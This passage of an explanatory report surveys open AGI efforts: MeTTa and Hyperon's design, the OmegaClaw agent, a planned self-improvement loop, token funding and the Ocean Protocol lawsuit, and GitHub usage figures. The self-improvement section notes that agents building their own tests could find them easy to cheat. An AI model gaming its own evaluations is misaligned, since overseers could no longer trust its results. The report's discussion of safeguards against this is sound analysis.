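4. MeTTa puts this value into the last part of the query and returns `(Inferred (Mortal Plato))`.

The query and the stored rule both had blanks, and MeTTa filled in both sets, a process called unification. Potapov writes that the team considered using an existing database but found none whose queries supported unification, which was one reason for building a new Atomspace.

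MeTTa can also run a program by following equations. In another example, the Atomspace already records that Fritz croaks and that Fritz eats flies. Two equations then state that frogs are green, and that a frog is something that croaks and eats flies:

```
(= (green $x) (frog $x))
(= (frog $x) (and (croaks $x) (eat_flies $x)))
```

To evaluate `(green Fritz)`, MeTTa replaces it with `(frog Fritz)`, then with the two conditions, and gets `True`. For `(green Sam)`, it goes through the same steps but has no information about Sam, so it stops at `(and (croaks Sam) (eat_flies Sam))` without concluding that Sam is not green. A programmer can also run the definitions backwards by asking for a green `$x`, and MeTTa finds Fritz.

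Because these equations are ordinary entries in the Atomspace, a program can search for them, delete them and add new ones while it is running. It could find every rule that mentions frogs and replace the definition with a stricter one. Potapov contrasts this with a reasoning system written in Python, whose knowledge may be open to inspection but whose procedures are code the system can't reason about. The Hyperon team wanted an AGI to be able to examine and improve its own methods, so those methods had to be in a form the system could read.

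A MeTTa program can call a neural network, but the network is a grounded atom, so a query cannot inspect its contents as it can those of a MeTTa definition. A system that relies more on neural networks can therefore inspect less of itself.

The same flexibility makes MeTTa difficult for people, although ease of use was one reason for the rewrite. Adam Vandervorst, one of its developers, gives the example `(= (succ $x) (S $x))`, a standard way to define the next number after x. MeTTa has almost no reserved words, so someone could rename the parts and write it as `(If (Has $money) (make $money))`, which hides what it does. Vandervorst also describes a developer who used a comma to mean a pair. The team later gave the comma its special meaning in queries, which broke the developer's code. He expected MeTTa to need much better documentation and editing tools before a wider group could use it.

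### Speed and the first alpha release

Hyperon has several programs for running MeTTa. Its developer forum describes the original, Hyperon Experimental, as a reference version for trying out ideas. Patrick Hammer, who had earlier co-written the NARS program ONA, wrote another called PeTTa, which translates MeTTa into the older logic language Prolog. In *MeTTa language transpiler*, he reports that PeTTa is on average at least about 500 times faster than Hyperon Experimental. He has promised to publish benchmarks that others could repeat.

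This is a large improvement, but over a slow program the same project built for experiments. To find out whether Hyperon has fixed the problem that led to the rewrite, someone would have to compare it with the old OpenCog on the same queries and measure how much time a program loses passing data to and from a neural network.

The team is also building MORK, an engine for storing and searching very large Atomspaces in memory. Its project page, *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, describes potential speedups of "thousands to millions of times" in important cases, which should not count as measured results.

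The ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, released Hyperon Alpha 1 on November 13, 2025, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. It released an early version of a blockchain, ASI:Chain, on the same day. Alpha 1 included new versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, and a way to write prototypes in Python and convert them to MeTTa. IT Brief Australia, a trade publication, described it as a framework for experimentation.

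Goertzel called the new Atomspace and MeTTa "extremely fast and scalable", but the ASI Alliance's announcement gives no speed figures or task results. According to the announcement, "sparse, pattern-heavy tasks" were already fast, and later modules would handle denser work. In a sparse task, most possible connections are absent, as in a graph of facts where each person is linked to only a few others. Neural networks mostly do dense work, multiplying large tables in which nearly every number matters. The work left for later modules was therefore close to what the old OpenCog had done too slowly.

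### PRIMUS

PRIMUS, the successor to CogPrime, is now the plan for building a mind with the Hyperon framework. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported in December 2025 that Goertzel had recently released a detailed whitepaper on Hyperon and PRIMUS. According to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, PRIMUS runs two loops on one Atomspace. One pursues the system's current goals, while the other runs in the background, looking for patterns and tidying up the system's knowledge. In a game like Minecraft, the first loop might plan a shelter while the second finds that monsters appear only after dark, which the first can then use.

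Much of the design is familiar from CogPrime:

| Job | CogPrime | PRIMUS |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain reasoning | PLN | PLN, in a new mathematical form |
| Learning programs | MOSES | MOSES or similar methods |
| Allocating attention | ECAN | ECAN, with several types of attention |
| Finding patterns | A search for frequent patterns | WILLIAM, which looks for ways to compress data |
| Motivation | OpenPsi | MetaMo |
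| Choosing subgoals | PLN and ECAN | SubRep, which requires a certificate for each new subgoal |
| Reusing skills in new tasks | PLN and other general methods | TransWeave |
| Neural networks | DeSTIN | Existing networks, or networks stored inside the Atomspace |

The last row shows the biggest change. PRIMUS can treat an existing neural network as an outside module and pass its outputs to the reasoning system. It can also store a network's numbers in the Atomspace, through a component called QuantiMORK, and train the network there by predictive coding, in which each layer learns from its errors in predicting the others. The second method is meant to let logic and learning work on the same data without the slow transfers that hampered the link to Torch.

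NARS has also become part of Hyperon. *NARS implementation in MeTTA* (Isaev, 2024) describes a version that includes NARS's logic, memory and way of allocating attention. Wang intended NARS to be a complete theory of intelligence, but in Hyperon it is one of several reasoning systems that a developer can choose.

### OmegaClaw

In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues described language models as "far from the core" of Hyperon. They thought such models struggled with systematic reasoning over many steps and with finding important new theorems. Later models have made that judgement out of date. But they already expected language models to be useful, and Potapov described two ways to use them. A language model could be the main controller and query a symbolic memory, or a symbolic system could be the controller and use the language model as one of its specialised skills. He thought adding a knowledge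 graph and a reasoner to an existing model was probably not enough for human-level AGI, and that Hyperon made more sense for the second approach.

OmegaClaw, the first Hyperon system that ordinary people could easily talk to, uses the first approach. It began when Goertzel challenged Hammer to make a better version of OpenClaw, an agent that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as files and web searches. Goertzel recalls in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* that Hammer's first version had a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa and a dozen or so in another language. The first agent built with OmegaClaw, Max Botnick, talks to staff on SingularityNET's internal chat server.

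The control loop at the program's core is still only about 200 lines long, and users can read and change all of it. The loop runs on PeTTa and uses a language model either from an outside provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or on the user's own computer. In a public copy of ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw-Core*, about 76% of the code is Python and 16% is MeTTa.

The developers' guide, *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, lists three kinds of memory: working memory, long-term memory and the Atomspace. By default, each prompt to the language model includes up to 30,000 characters of recent history, and a search of stored memories returns up to 20 items. The agent saves each memory with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can find related items even if the wording is different.

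OmegaClaw keeps working between messages. After a person writes to it, it can take up to 50 turns before going idle, and then it runs one turn every ten minutes. This lets it return to an unfinished task or send a reminder. It can also run commands on the user's computer and change its own skills, and the ASI Alliance strongly advises running it in an isolated environment.

### One request, step by step

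Suppose a user types "Give me technical analysis for AMZN" (Amazon's stock symbol) in a chat channel.

1. The loop receives the message and writes a prompt for the language model. The prompt includes recent history, the results of the last skills used, and a list of available skills with a one-line description of each. One of these lines describes a skill for analysing stocks.
2. The language model decides that this skill fits and returns the expression `(tech-analysis "AMZN")`.
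3. MeTTa matches the expression with a stored equation, in which `$ticker` stands for any stock symbol. It fills in "AMZN" and calls a Python function.
4. The function sets up a temporary agent, which sends the request to a separate stock-analysis program on the internet. The exchange usually takes 30 to 60 seconds.
5. That program looks up 14 standard indicators. One is the average of the last 20 daily closing prices, which in the guide's example rose from 177.02 to 177.47. The program labels any increase "BUY" and any decrease "SELL", which is a very crude rule.
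6. The results go back to OmegaClaw, and the language model turns them into a reply.

The symbolic part of the system did little here. The language model matched the request to a skill, and MeTTa looked up the function to call, which a few lines of Python could also have done.

NAL and PLN are available as skills too, and again the language model decides when to call them. If a question needs logic, the model turns the relevant facts into formal statements and attaches numbers to them. NAL or PLN then works out the conclusion and its confidence, and the user can check every step. The ASI Alliance advertises these "auditable proof trails" as an advantage over ordinary agents. But the language model may have written the statements that the trail starts from. If it made up the numbers or misread the question, the premises will be wrong even though the inference from them is correct.

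Goertzel wants to move control gradually from the language model to the Atomspace, which would bring OmegaClaw closer to Potapov's second approach. He calls OmegaClaw's current use of Hyperon's symbolic reasoning "rather light". The system doesn't yet have a sophisticated way of choosing which inferences to make, a way of inventing new concepts, or trained connections between the language model's internal activity and the Atomspace.

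### Comparing OmegaClaw with a language model alone

So far, the evidence that Hyperon improves on the language model is mostly Goertzel's impression. He finds "noticeably more sense of a there there" in OmegaClaw's agents than in a plain chatbot or an ordinary agent, and supports this with a long conversation in which Max discussed an audit of its own beliefs. He knows such impressions can mislead, since many people thought the robot Sophia was far more aware than it was, despite his attempts to correct them.

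A useful comparison would give the same language model the same tasks, tools and computing budget in four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | Nothing |
| Language model in an ordinary agent loop | Tools, repeated attempts and a plain text memory |
| OmegaClaw with NAL and PLN switched off | MeTTa and the Atomspace |
| Full OmegaClaw | Formal reasoning |

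The difference between the first two would show the value of having a loop at all, regardless of Hyperon. To show that Hyperon helps, the third arrangement would have to beat the second, or the fourth would have to beat the third, on tasks the developers had not seen and over enough runs to rule out luck. The best tasks would be ones where symbolic memory ought to help, such as keeping track of conflicting reports over several weeks and judging how far to trust each one. Researchers would also need to account for the extra time and cost, because a language model might do just as well if given more time.

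Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. In August 2026, after the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco, Goertzel and his colleagues met to plan how their agents could help build better agents, and they needed a set of tests to measure progress. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel writes that "we don't yet actually have that battery of cognitive tasks".

### The proposed tests and self-improvement loop

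At the conference, Goertzel had met many people who were asking their agents to turn a pile of AGI papers into one working program. He thought the approach had promise but would fail if they added dozens of parts at once, because each part needs a lot of adjustment before it works at full scale.

His alternative is to add one part at a time. A group of OmegaClaw agents would first take a set of tests, then choose a mechanism from the research literature, write the code for it and add it to a copy of the system. The original and the copy would take the tests under the same conditions, and the agents would adjust the new mechanism until they could decide whether to keep, set aside or reject it. A new part could run alongside the old one without controlling anything until it had proved useful. People would step in when the agents got stuck, and would decide on goals, values and acceptable risks.

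The planned test suite has ten environments, including a maze, a simulated ecology, a robot garden, a software repository, a set of mathematical proofs and a virtual science laboratory. Goertzel says he tried to come up with something simple and elegant but failed. He wants the suite to produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a single score, and to give the weakest abilities at least as much weight as the average.

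Several features of the plan would make the results more trustworthy. For each test, the team would train narrow AI systems to score as high as possible, which would reveal whether the test was too easy or had a shortcut. It would also replace parts of an agent with perfect ones to find the source of a failure. If an agent that gets lost in the maze does well once it has a perfect map, the problem was its own map rather than its planning. The team would also keep some tests hidden until the agents' code was finished.

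The plan would also finally test cognitive synergy. To study three mechanisms, the team would run eight versions of the system, with none of the mechanisms, each one alone, each pair and all three. Suppose the basic system scores 50, one mechanism alone raises this to 55 and another alone raises it to 54. If their effects add up, the two together should score 59. A score of 70 would be evidence of synergy, and a score of 52 would mean that the mechanisms interfere.

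This method can't cover a whole mind, because 20 mechanisms have more than a million combinations. Goertzel also suggests that performance might jump only when all 20 are present. But he also predicts that a good mechanism should improve at least some measurements as soon as it is added, even if it makes others worse, and this is much easier to check.

The agents would build most of the tests used to evaluate them. Goertzel's hidden tests and narrow AI systems are partly a safeguard against this, and he plans to include deliberately bad agents to check that they score badly. He acknowledges that the loop could stall, that the tests could be too expensive or too easy to cheat, and that the mechanisms might not work well together. He also says that "one impressive demonstration" would not count as real progress, which rules out his conversation with Max.

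## How the projects were funded

Goertzel's planned tests will need paid staff and a lot of computing time. For most of OpenCog's history, the people who could pay for these wanted something else, such as a virtual pet, a talking robot or better financial predictions. OpenNARS and MicroPsi began as university research, which gave their designers more freedom but kept the teams small.

### OpenCog's early backers

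Novamente did contract work for other companies, including the virtual dogs. The contracts paid for programmers and gave them a reason to get parts of the code working. But a customer who wanted a virtual dog that could fetch had no reason to pay for research into whether PLN helps MOSES.

The Singularity Institute asked for less in return for its funding. It shared the cost of starting OpenCog and hired two programmers because it wanted a public project that other researchers could join. Google's payments to students were similar but covered only a summer's work. The institute later concentrated on the mathematics of AI safety and stopped supporting OpenCog.

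Hong Kong then became the project's main base. The government's Innovation and Technology Fund, which supports applied research, gave grants for OpenCog work at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where the team built game characters. Hanson Robotics wanted robots that could hold an audience's attention, so the developers working with it spent their time on dialogue and facial expressions. Aidyia, the financial firm, wanted predictions that its competitors did not have, so it had good reason to keep its methods private.

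Each backer paid for one part of OpenCog or one use of it. Nobody paid mainly to join the parts together, although that was the point of the design. This probably helps explain why OpenCog ended up with many components but little evidence about how they worked together.

### SingularityNET's token sale

Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 to provide decentralised infrastructure for AGI. Its first product was an online marketplace where developers could sell AI services, such as image recognition. To pay for it, SingularityNET sold a cryptocurrency token, later known as AGIX. Such a token is an entry in a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, and its owner can spend it or trade it on an exchange. According to DEXTools' *What Is SingularityNET (AGIX, ASI Alliance)?*, the public sale in December 2017 raised $36 million in under a minute.

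SingularityNET's tokens would gain value only if other people wanted them, either to pay for AI services or in the hope that the price would rise. Buyers received no shares in a company and no special right to OpenCog, whose code was free. SingularityNET could spend the proceeds immediately. It also kept some tokens, and the amount it could raise from them later depended on their market price.

The sale changed the scale of Goertzel's work. The $36 million it raised would pay 60 people $100,000 a year for six years, but some of it had to be spent on building the marketplace, which was a separate engineering project from AGI research.

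### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

On March 27, 2024, SingularityNET announced that it would merge its token with those of two other blockchain projects: Fetch.ai, which made software agents that could trade with one another, and Ocean Protocol, which made tools for sharing and selling data. They called the group the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, with Goertzel as chief executive and Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman. *What Caused the Fetch.ai-Ocean Protocol Dispute?* (Tsentsura, 2025) puts the combined market value of the three tokens at more than $7.6 billion.

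The projects could not have spent nearly that much. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and the price would have dropped long before the owners sold them all.

The merger used Fetch.ai's existing token, FET, instead of creating a new one, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Holders of SingularityNET's token, AGIX, could exchange 1,000 AGIX for about 433 FET, and the rate for Ocean's token, OCEAN, was almost the same. The exchange was voluntary. CUDOS, which supplies computing power, joined in September 2024.

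The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) described the plan as possibly the largest decentralised joint venture ever proposed. Partners in a joint venture often set up a jointly owned company to run the shared business, but here each foundation kept its own governance and store of tokens. If one partner sold a large amount of FET, the price would fall for all of them, but the others had no direct way to prevent the sale.

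### Ocean's exit and the lawsuit

Ocean's foundation left the Alliance on October 9, 2025, saying it wanted independent funding and control of its own token. A week later, Sheikh publicly accused Ocean of misusing tokens meant for its community. He offered a $250,000 reward for the names of the people who controlled the wallet, then said he would drop every legal claim if Ocean returned the tokens.

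Talks did not settle the matter, and on November 4 Fetch.ai and three token holders filed a class action in a federal court in New York. CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures* sets out their allegations. Ocean had about 700 million OCEAN that it had described as a fund for community rewards. The plaintiffs allege that Ocean moved the tokens to a company in the Cayman Islands, exchanged 661 million OCEAN for 286 million FET, and sold about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of the circulating supply. They accuse Ocean and its founders of fraud and breach of contract, among other things.

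Ocean's foundation contests the claims, and its lawyer called the case "a very strange lawsuit" designed for social media. The defendants argued in February 2026 that the New York court had no jurisdiction over them, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025). Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* describes the litigation as unresolved in mid-2026. SingularityNET is not a plaintiff. Goertzel said Ocean's actions had "very unpleasantly surprised" him but left the legal questions to the lawyers.

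The plaintiffs say over $100 million was involved, while *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, an open letter from the ASI Alliance, cites Ocean's own figure of about $22.4 million raised by the Cayman company. If the company had sold all 263 million FET for $22.4 million, it would have received less than 9 cents per token, but FET still traded at about 26 cents in late October 2025. The company therefore either sold far fewer tokens than the plaintiffs allege or raised more than $22.4 million.

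Ocean's sales also cannot explain most of FET's fall in price. The lawsuit and the Alliance's letter both date the exchange of tokens to July 1, 2025, a year after the price began to fall. Tsentsura dates the exchange to July 2024 and notes that FET began a long decline that month, eventually losing over 70% of its value. Ocean blames the decline on its partners' token sales and a poor investment by Fetch.ai.

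The fall in FET's price affected everyone who had exchanged AGIX for it. FET peaked at $3.47 in March 2024. CoinMarketCap's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance price* shows it at about 12 cents in 2026, with all the tokens in circulation worth $297 million. At that price, $1,000 of FET bought at the peak would be worth about $35.

### ASI:Chain and the search for income

The Alliance plans to make its token useful mainly through ASI:Chain, a new blockchain for AI agents. The DevNet, an early version released alongside Hyperon Alpha 1, came with free test tokens so programmers could try it. BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) listed a public test network for 2026 and full operation for late 2026 or early 2027. The test network opened on December 8, 2026, the same day SingularityNET began admitting the first 100 users to Omega Hive, a platform where people work with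 teams of agents built on Hyperon.

The chain has already influenced the research. ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents* (2025) describes how MeTTa became the chain's language for smart contracts, programs that a blockchain runs automatically. MeTTa code for the chain is translated largely into Rholang, an existing blockchain language, and partly into operations for MORK. All the computers checking a smart contract have to get exactly the same result, while a program searching for new ideas may work better if it makes some choices at random. One language can support both, but building and maintaining the blockchain side takes work that doesn't test whether Hyperon can think.

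The Alliance also sells computing through ASI:Cloud, which left its trial stage in December 2025. In *ASI Alliance Chain Launch*, Noda calls it the group's "production revenue engine" but gives no revenue figure. The Alliance was formed to provide an alternative to the big technology companies, but it is trying to earn money by running language models those companies trained, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

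### Tokens as a way to pay for public research

The best argument for token finance is that Hyperon might not exist without it. Goertzel argues in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that people chasing short-term rewards find it very hard to pursue a design with many parts, because most of the benefit comes only when all the parts work together. An ordinary investor would probably also have wanted to own the code or keep it private. Token buyers demanded neither, and nine years after the sale SingularityNET still had a substantial research effort. One of its agents, Max, works alongside about 60 AGI researchers.

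However, most token buyers want short-term gains too. A product launch or a new partnership can raise the token's price within hours, while a careful experiment showing that a component doesn't help would more likely lower it. A project that depends on the price has a reason to announce things often and little reason to publish disappointing comparisons. This may partly explain why basic comparisons, such as OmegaClaw against a language model alone, were still missing in 2026, though it doesn't show that SingularityNET withheld any.

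Token funding also lacks expert review. A public funding agency asks specialists to judge a proposal and can refuse a second grant if the first produced nothing. A token holder who is unhappy with the research can only sell, usually to someone who knows no more about it. The budget rises and falls with the cryptocurrency market, so a team may have to shrink for reasons unrelated to its results.

Token sales can quickly raise money for open research that has no obvious customer. They are a much worse way to check whether the research is good, and the public bears the losses.

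Goertzel now appears to want other sources of money as well. In 2026 he was looking for investors and business partners for a new organisation, OpenBGI. Its foundation would control the open research, and a commercial arm would set up joint ventures in fields such as medicine and robotics. SingularityNET and its allies would supply tokens only "where needed". Goertzel criticises OpenAI for combining a commercial company with a nonprofit that had "no money and no teeth". OpenBGI would also combine a company with a foundation, so its independence will depend on whether the foundation's control is irrevocable, as he promises.

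### OpenNARS on a university salary

OpenNARS has had the simplest finances of the three. Temple University paid Wang as a faculty member, and students and volunteers did much of the programming. Hammer worked on ONA as a doctoral student there, while Geldart contributed from outside Wang's group. Researchers employed by Swedish universities later ran many of the experiments comparing ONA with other programs.

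The clearest case of a company partnership is the street-camera project, which Hammer, Lofthouse and Wang carried out with engineers from Cisco, a maker of networking equipment. Cisco had a commercial interest in software that could interpret footage from many cameras at once. The project moved NARS towards practical monitoring without changing its basic logic.

A university expects its professors to teach and publish but leaves them largely free to choose their subject, so Wang could work on one theory for decades, through periods when few investors would have supported it. The disadvantage was that experiments were mostly limited to what one or two people could run, and nobody had the staff to find out how NARS would handle millions of beliefs.

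Some of SingularityNET's money now supports related work. Omega Hive uses NAL's revision rule when a user corrects an agent's belief, so Wang's logic has reached new users through a project that works very differently from his own.

### From MicroPsi to factory robots

MicroPsi also began in universities, but some of its developers later started a company. Ronnie Vuine, who had written about the first version with Bach in 2007, co-founded Micropsi Industries in Berlin in 2014. It raised $2.5 million in June 2017 and $6.08 million in October 2018, according to The Robot Report's *Micropsi Industries raises $6M for robot control software* (2018). Smaller rounds brought the total to $9 million, and the company had 15 employees. It raised another $30 million in 2022, as *Micropsi Raises $30M to Scale Automation, Adds Managing Director* (2022) reports, and listed Siemens Energy and the car-parts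 maker ZF among its customers. An undated Micropsi Industries company profile gives a staff of more than 60.

The total of about $39 million is slightly more than SingularityNET's token sale raised. But investors were paying for a product called MIRAI, which helps industrial robot arms with tasks such as plugging in a cable. A worker guides the arm by the wrist several times while cameras record what happens. MIRAI trains a deep neural network on these demonstrations. The network controls the arm's movement, updating it 15 to 30 times a second, so the robot can adjust when a part isn't exactly where expected.

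Very little of the MicroPsi architecture seems to have survived in MIRAI. In an interview with Crowe (2018), in *Q&A*, Vuine described MIRAI's skills as "collected intuitions" about good movements and said it "is not designed to do any reasoning or take large decisions". He did not mention needs, modulators or node nets. A factory robot doesn't have to choose between goals, as a MicroPsi agent does, because its task is already set. Vuine also advised customers to use MIRAI only for the fiddly parts of a task and to program the rest in the usual way.

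Some people and interests carried over from MicroPsi to the company. The company says its founders had long wanted to build systems that learn from the "messy reality" they later have to work in, which was also an aim of MicroPsi. Herger was working there when she and Bach published their paper on request confirmation networks in 2015, so the company contributed to the open research in its early years. But the later investment was for a reliable industrial tool, and it is almost no evidence for or against the Psi theory.

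### Was money the problem?

The sums look small compared with those of the large AI laboratories. The table compares money raised, on the left, with mostly money spent, on the right. DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, which built AlphaGo.

| Year | Open projects and related companies | Large laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | SingularityNET: $36 million; Micropsi Industries: $2.5 million | OpenAI: about $30 million; DeepMind: about $440 million |
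| 2018 | Micropsi Industries: $6.08 million | DeepMind: a loss of about $570 million |
| 2022 | Micropsi Industries: $30 million | OpenAI: about $540 million |
| 2026 | OpenBGI: still seeking investors | Computing commitments of around $100 billion, by Goertzel's account |

Lack of money is one explanation for the failure of the open projects, and it fits the early years well. Webmind ran out of funding and closed before its team could try the central processes together. OpenCog then had to depend on contracts, so its few programmers also had customers to satisfy. They were never likely to finish CogPrime, which needed at least half a dozen difficult components to work at the same time.

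The explanation fits less well after 2017. SingularityNET's token sale brought in slightly more than OpenAI, then a nonprofit, spent in all of 2017. About a quarter of OpenAI's spending that year, $7.9 million, went to cloud computing. OpenAI released its first GPT language model in 2018, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Hyperon's first alpha release came eight years after the token sale. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI had wealthy donors and could expect more money, while SingularityNET also had a marketplace to build. But the funding gap was much smaller in 2017 than it became as language models improved.

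That supports the other explanation, that the projects attracted little money because their results were weak. This explanation is also incomplete, since investors sometimes pay before the public sees any results. *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever* (Chen, 2026) describes a reported $5 billion investment by the chip maker Nvidia in Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that had published no model and sold no product in two years. However, Nvidia had received a rare look inside the laboratory, whose founder, Ilya Sutskever, had been OpenAI's chief scientist. Goertzel also points to the Astera Institute, which has committed more than $1 billion to an AGI programme with a mission much like OpenCog's. By 2026 there was plenty of money for alternatives to bigger language models, but these backers chose researchers with a stronger record of results.

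Lack of money and lack of results probably reinforced each other. The developers could not finish a complete system without funding, and they could not show investors what the design could do until they had one. But they could have produced some evidence without a complete system. Even in 2008, OpenCog could probably have afforded to compare MOSES with and without PLN's help, and a clear improvement would have given investors a reason to fund the next step.

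## How many people used and developed the software

The founders hoped volunteers would do the work they couldn't pay for. OpenCog attracted more than 160 programmers over its history, which is a lot for a research project, but by the mid-2020s only one to three people were maintaining its original system. By then, the NARS developers had spread their work over at least nine versions of the same design.

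### Stars, forks and contributors

OpenCog and OpenNARS keep their code on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. Users can star a repository (a project's folder of code), which works like a bookmark, or fork it, which creates a personal copy. The figures in the table come from the GitHub pages of OpenCog (OpenCog in 2025, OpenCog in 2026) and OpenNARS, except for the last row, which covers Cognee, a popular open-source memory system for AI agents, and comes from Star History's *topoteretes/cognee*.

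| Repository | Date | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog, main repository | April 2025 | 2,377 | 730 |
| OpenCog Atomspace | 2026 | 970 | 252 |
| OpenNARS | August 2026 | 424 | 89 |
| ONA | August 2026 | 119 | 53 |
| Cognee | April 2026 | 15,100 | 1,600 |

PyTorch, the neural network toolkit, had more than 80,000 GitHub stars by 2025, over 30 times as many as OpenCog's main repository. Cognee is a closer comparison because it gives AI programs a memory, which is also one of the Atomspace's functions. In under three years, Cognee gained about 16 times as many stars as the Atomspace.

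GitHub stars measure attention and don't expire. OpenCog's developers stopped maintaining the main repository in 2021. According to OpenCog's introductory notes, the remaining code is "bit-rotting" and some of it won't compile. Yet the repository went from 2,315 stars in 2024 to 2,411 in February 2026, when it was still gaining about six a month. GitHub's growth may be part of the reason. About 36 million developers joined in 2025, according to GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026), so more people might come across even an abandoned project. Star counts also leave out anyone who uses the software without starring it.

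The number of contributors is more informative, and OpenCog looks better by that measure. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / opencog / opencog* lists 25,327 commits (saved changes to the code) by 164 people. Cognee had fewer contributors, 146, but gained them much faster.

However, a few people did most of the work on OpenCog. One person made about 46% of the commits, based on the repository's Ecosyste.ms distribution score of 0.544, which is 1 minus the most active person's share. Linas Vepstas and Nil Geisweiller opened 99 of the 148 pull requests (proposed changes that others can discuss before accepting) listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / opencog / opencog issue stats*. Project members opened 124 in total, and everyone else opened 24.

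The Atomspace depends even more on one developer. According to Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source code, Vepstas has made 12,941 commits to the Atomspace's C++ code alone. Open Hub's figures also show that three people made 2,807 commits in the year to January 2026, up from 667 by one person the year before. But there was little outside review. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / opencog / atomspace issue stats*, two people opened 37 pull requests in one recent year. These drew about two comments in total, and the developers typically accepted them within three hours.

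Automatic measures can be misleading for a project this small. In 2025, Open Hub reported a "substantial increase in activity" in OpenCog's abandoned main repository and suggested that the open-source community might have "embraced this project", but the same page listed only one active contributor. Over half of the active projects on Open Hub also have only one developer, though most of them don't aim to build artificial general intelligence.

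Outside researchers used ONA much more than its 119 stars suggest. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon, Eberding and colleagues, and the psychologist Robert Johansson all published experiments with ONA, and none of them belonged to Wang's group at Temple. A few serious users like these can matter more to a research program than thousands of stars. MicroPsi's influence is harder to count because others, such as Sanyal and the developers of OpenPsi, mostly borrowed its ideas rather than its software.

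### The claim that 50 companies used OpenCog

Many descriptions of OpenCog say that more than 50 companies use it, including Huawei and Cisco. The claim comes from a single sentence in VentureBeat's *SingularityNET talks collaborative AI as its token sale hits 400% oversubscription*, from December 2017. The article gives no source for the number, and the only other company it names is Hanson Robotics. It doesn't explain whether "used" means that a company sold a product containing OpenCog, ran a trial, or had an employee who downloaded it.

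The article quotes only people at SingularityNET, apart from one general remark about AI by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The number probably came from the company, which was about to hold its token sale and so had an obvious interest in making OpenCog look widely used. Later writers repeated it as a current fact. Walker's *What is OpenCog?*, a glossary entry for the AI company Klu, repeats the figure and the names of Huawei and Cisco without a date or source.

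There is independent evidence for some of the names. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that Cisco and SingularityNET had used OpenCog's reasoning software to analyse the output of Cisco's neural networks. Goertzel described the work as smart traffic analytics in BetaNews' *New collaboration paves the way for Artificial General Intelligence*. Cisco also supported a laboratory at Hong Kong Polytechnic University that was trying to use OpenCog to find the causes of network faults. These were research collaborations. Cisco was also trying OpenNARS on street-camera video around the same time, so it evidently hadn't settled on either system.

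OpenCog's own page lists Hanson Robotics, Aidyia, MOZI and Rejuve.bio. Cisco brings the number of organisations with a documented connection to the software to five. Goertzel was chief scientist at both Aidyia and Hanson Robotics, so their choice of OpenCog is weak evidence that it could attract companies with no connection to him. Other companies may well have tried it privately, but the article doesn't establish that 50 companies tried it, let alone relied on it.

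ONA has fewer known uses, but they are more specific. In notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, its developers describe it as the main reasoning component of a system they built with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to help emergency workers while they drive and carry out their missions. The developers don't mention whether any emergency service adopted the system.

### Why newcomers gave up

Getting OpenCog to run could be hard. In the online discussion *Has anyone here ever tried to contribute to the OpenCog project?*, a commenter called Louie recalled downloading the code in November 2009 and failing to compile it. Louie found notes in the code about parts that Novamente had not yet released, and concluded that the public version was useless without them.

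OpenCog's developers strongly disagreed, replying that the core had always worked without private code, that their wiki had detailed instructions, and that they helped people who asked. But they acknowledged getting a lot of emails from people who couldn't compile the software, and one developer called the programming interface "really tough to understand and use". Running the virtual pet required two computers, or one computer simulating a second, because OpenCog needed Linux and the virtual world needed Windows.

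Louie may have been wrong about the missing code, but had wanted to contribute, assumed that only insiders could, and gave up without contacting the developers. The developers had no record of Louie on their mailing list and suspected the story was made up. Developers rarely hear from people who give up this way, so it is hard to estimate how many there were.

Installation was still complicated years later. OpenCog's final instructions for the main repository list nine other packages to build first. OpenNARS came in five repositories, with a user manual that its developers labelled "outdated". ONA takes only three commands to install but has far fewer GitHub stars than OpenNARS, so difficult installation can't fully explain why so few people used the software.

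The languages were another obstacle. OpenCog required some knowledge of Atomese and usually of Scheme, an older language that few programmers use. Hyperon required MeTTa, and NARS required Narsese. By contrast, a programmer who knows Python can start using Cognee straight away, and its developers advertise that it takes six lines of code. Narsese is useful only with one family of programs, whereas thousands of jobs use PyTorch. The knowledge could also go out of date quickly, as it did when the OpenCog team abandoned its rule engine and started again in a different language.

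None of these systems was plainly the best choice for any task. ONA's results against Q-learning were mixed, and there was no public comparison of OpenCog with other software for its uses in medicine and finance. A developer with a practical problem therefore had little reason to spend weeks learning either system, unless they were interested in the theory behind it.

### DriftScript, an easier way to write Narsese

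Seamus Brady, an independent researcher in Dublin, tried to remove one of these obstacles. Brady (2026), in *DriftScript*, presents a language that uses English keywords and translates them into Narsese. Here is a rule in Narsese:

```
<(light_on &/ ^press) =/> light_off>.
```

It means that if the light is on and the system then presses the switch, the light will go off. In DriftScript, the same rule is:

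```
(believe (predict (seq "light_on" (call ^press)) "light_off"))
```

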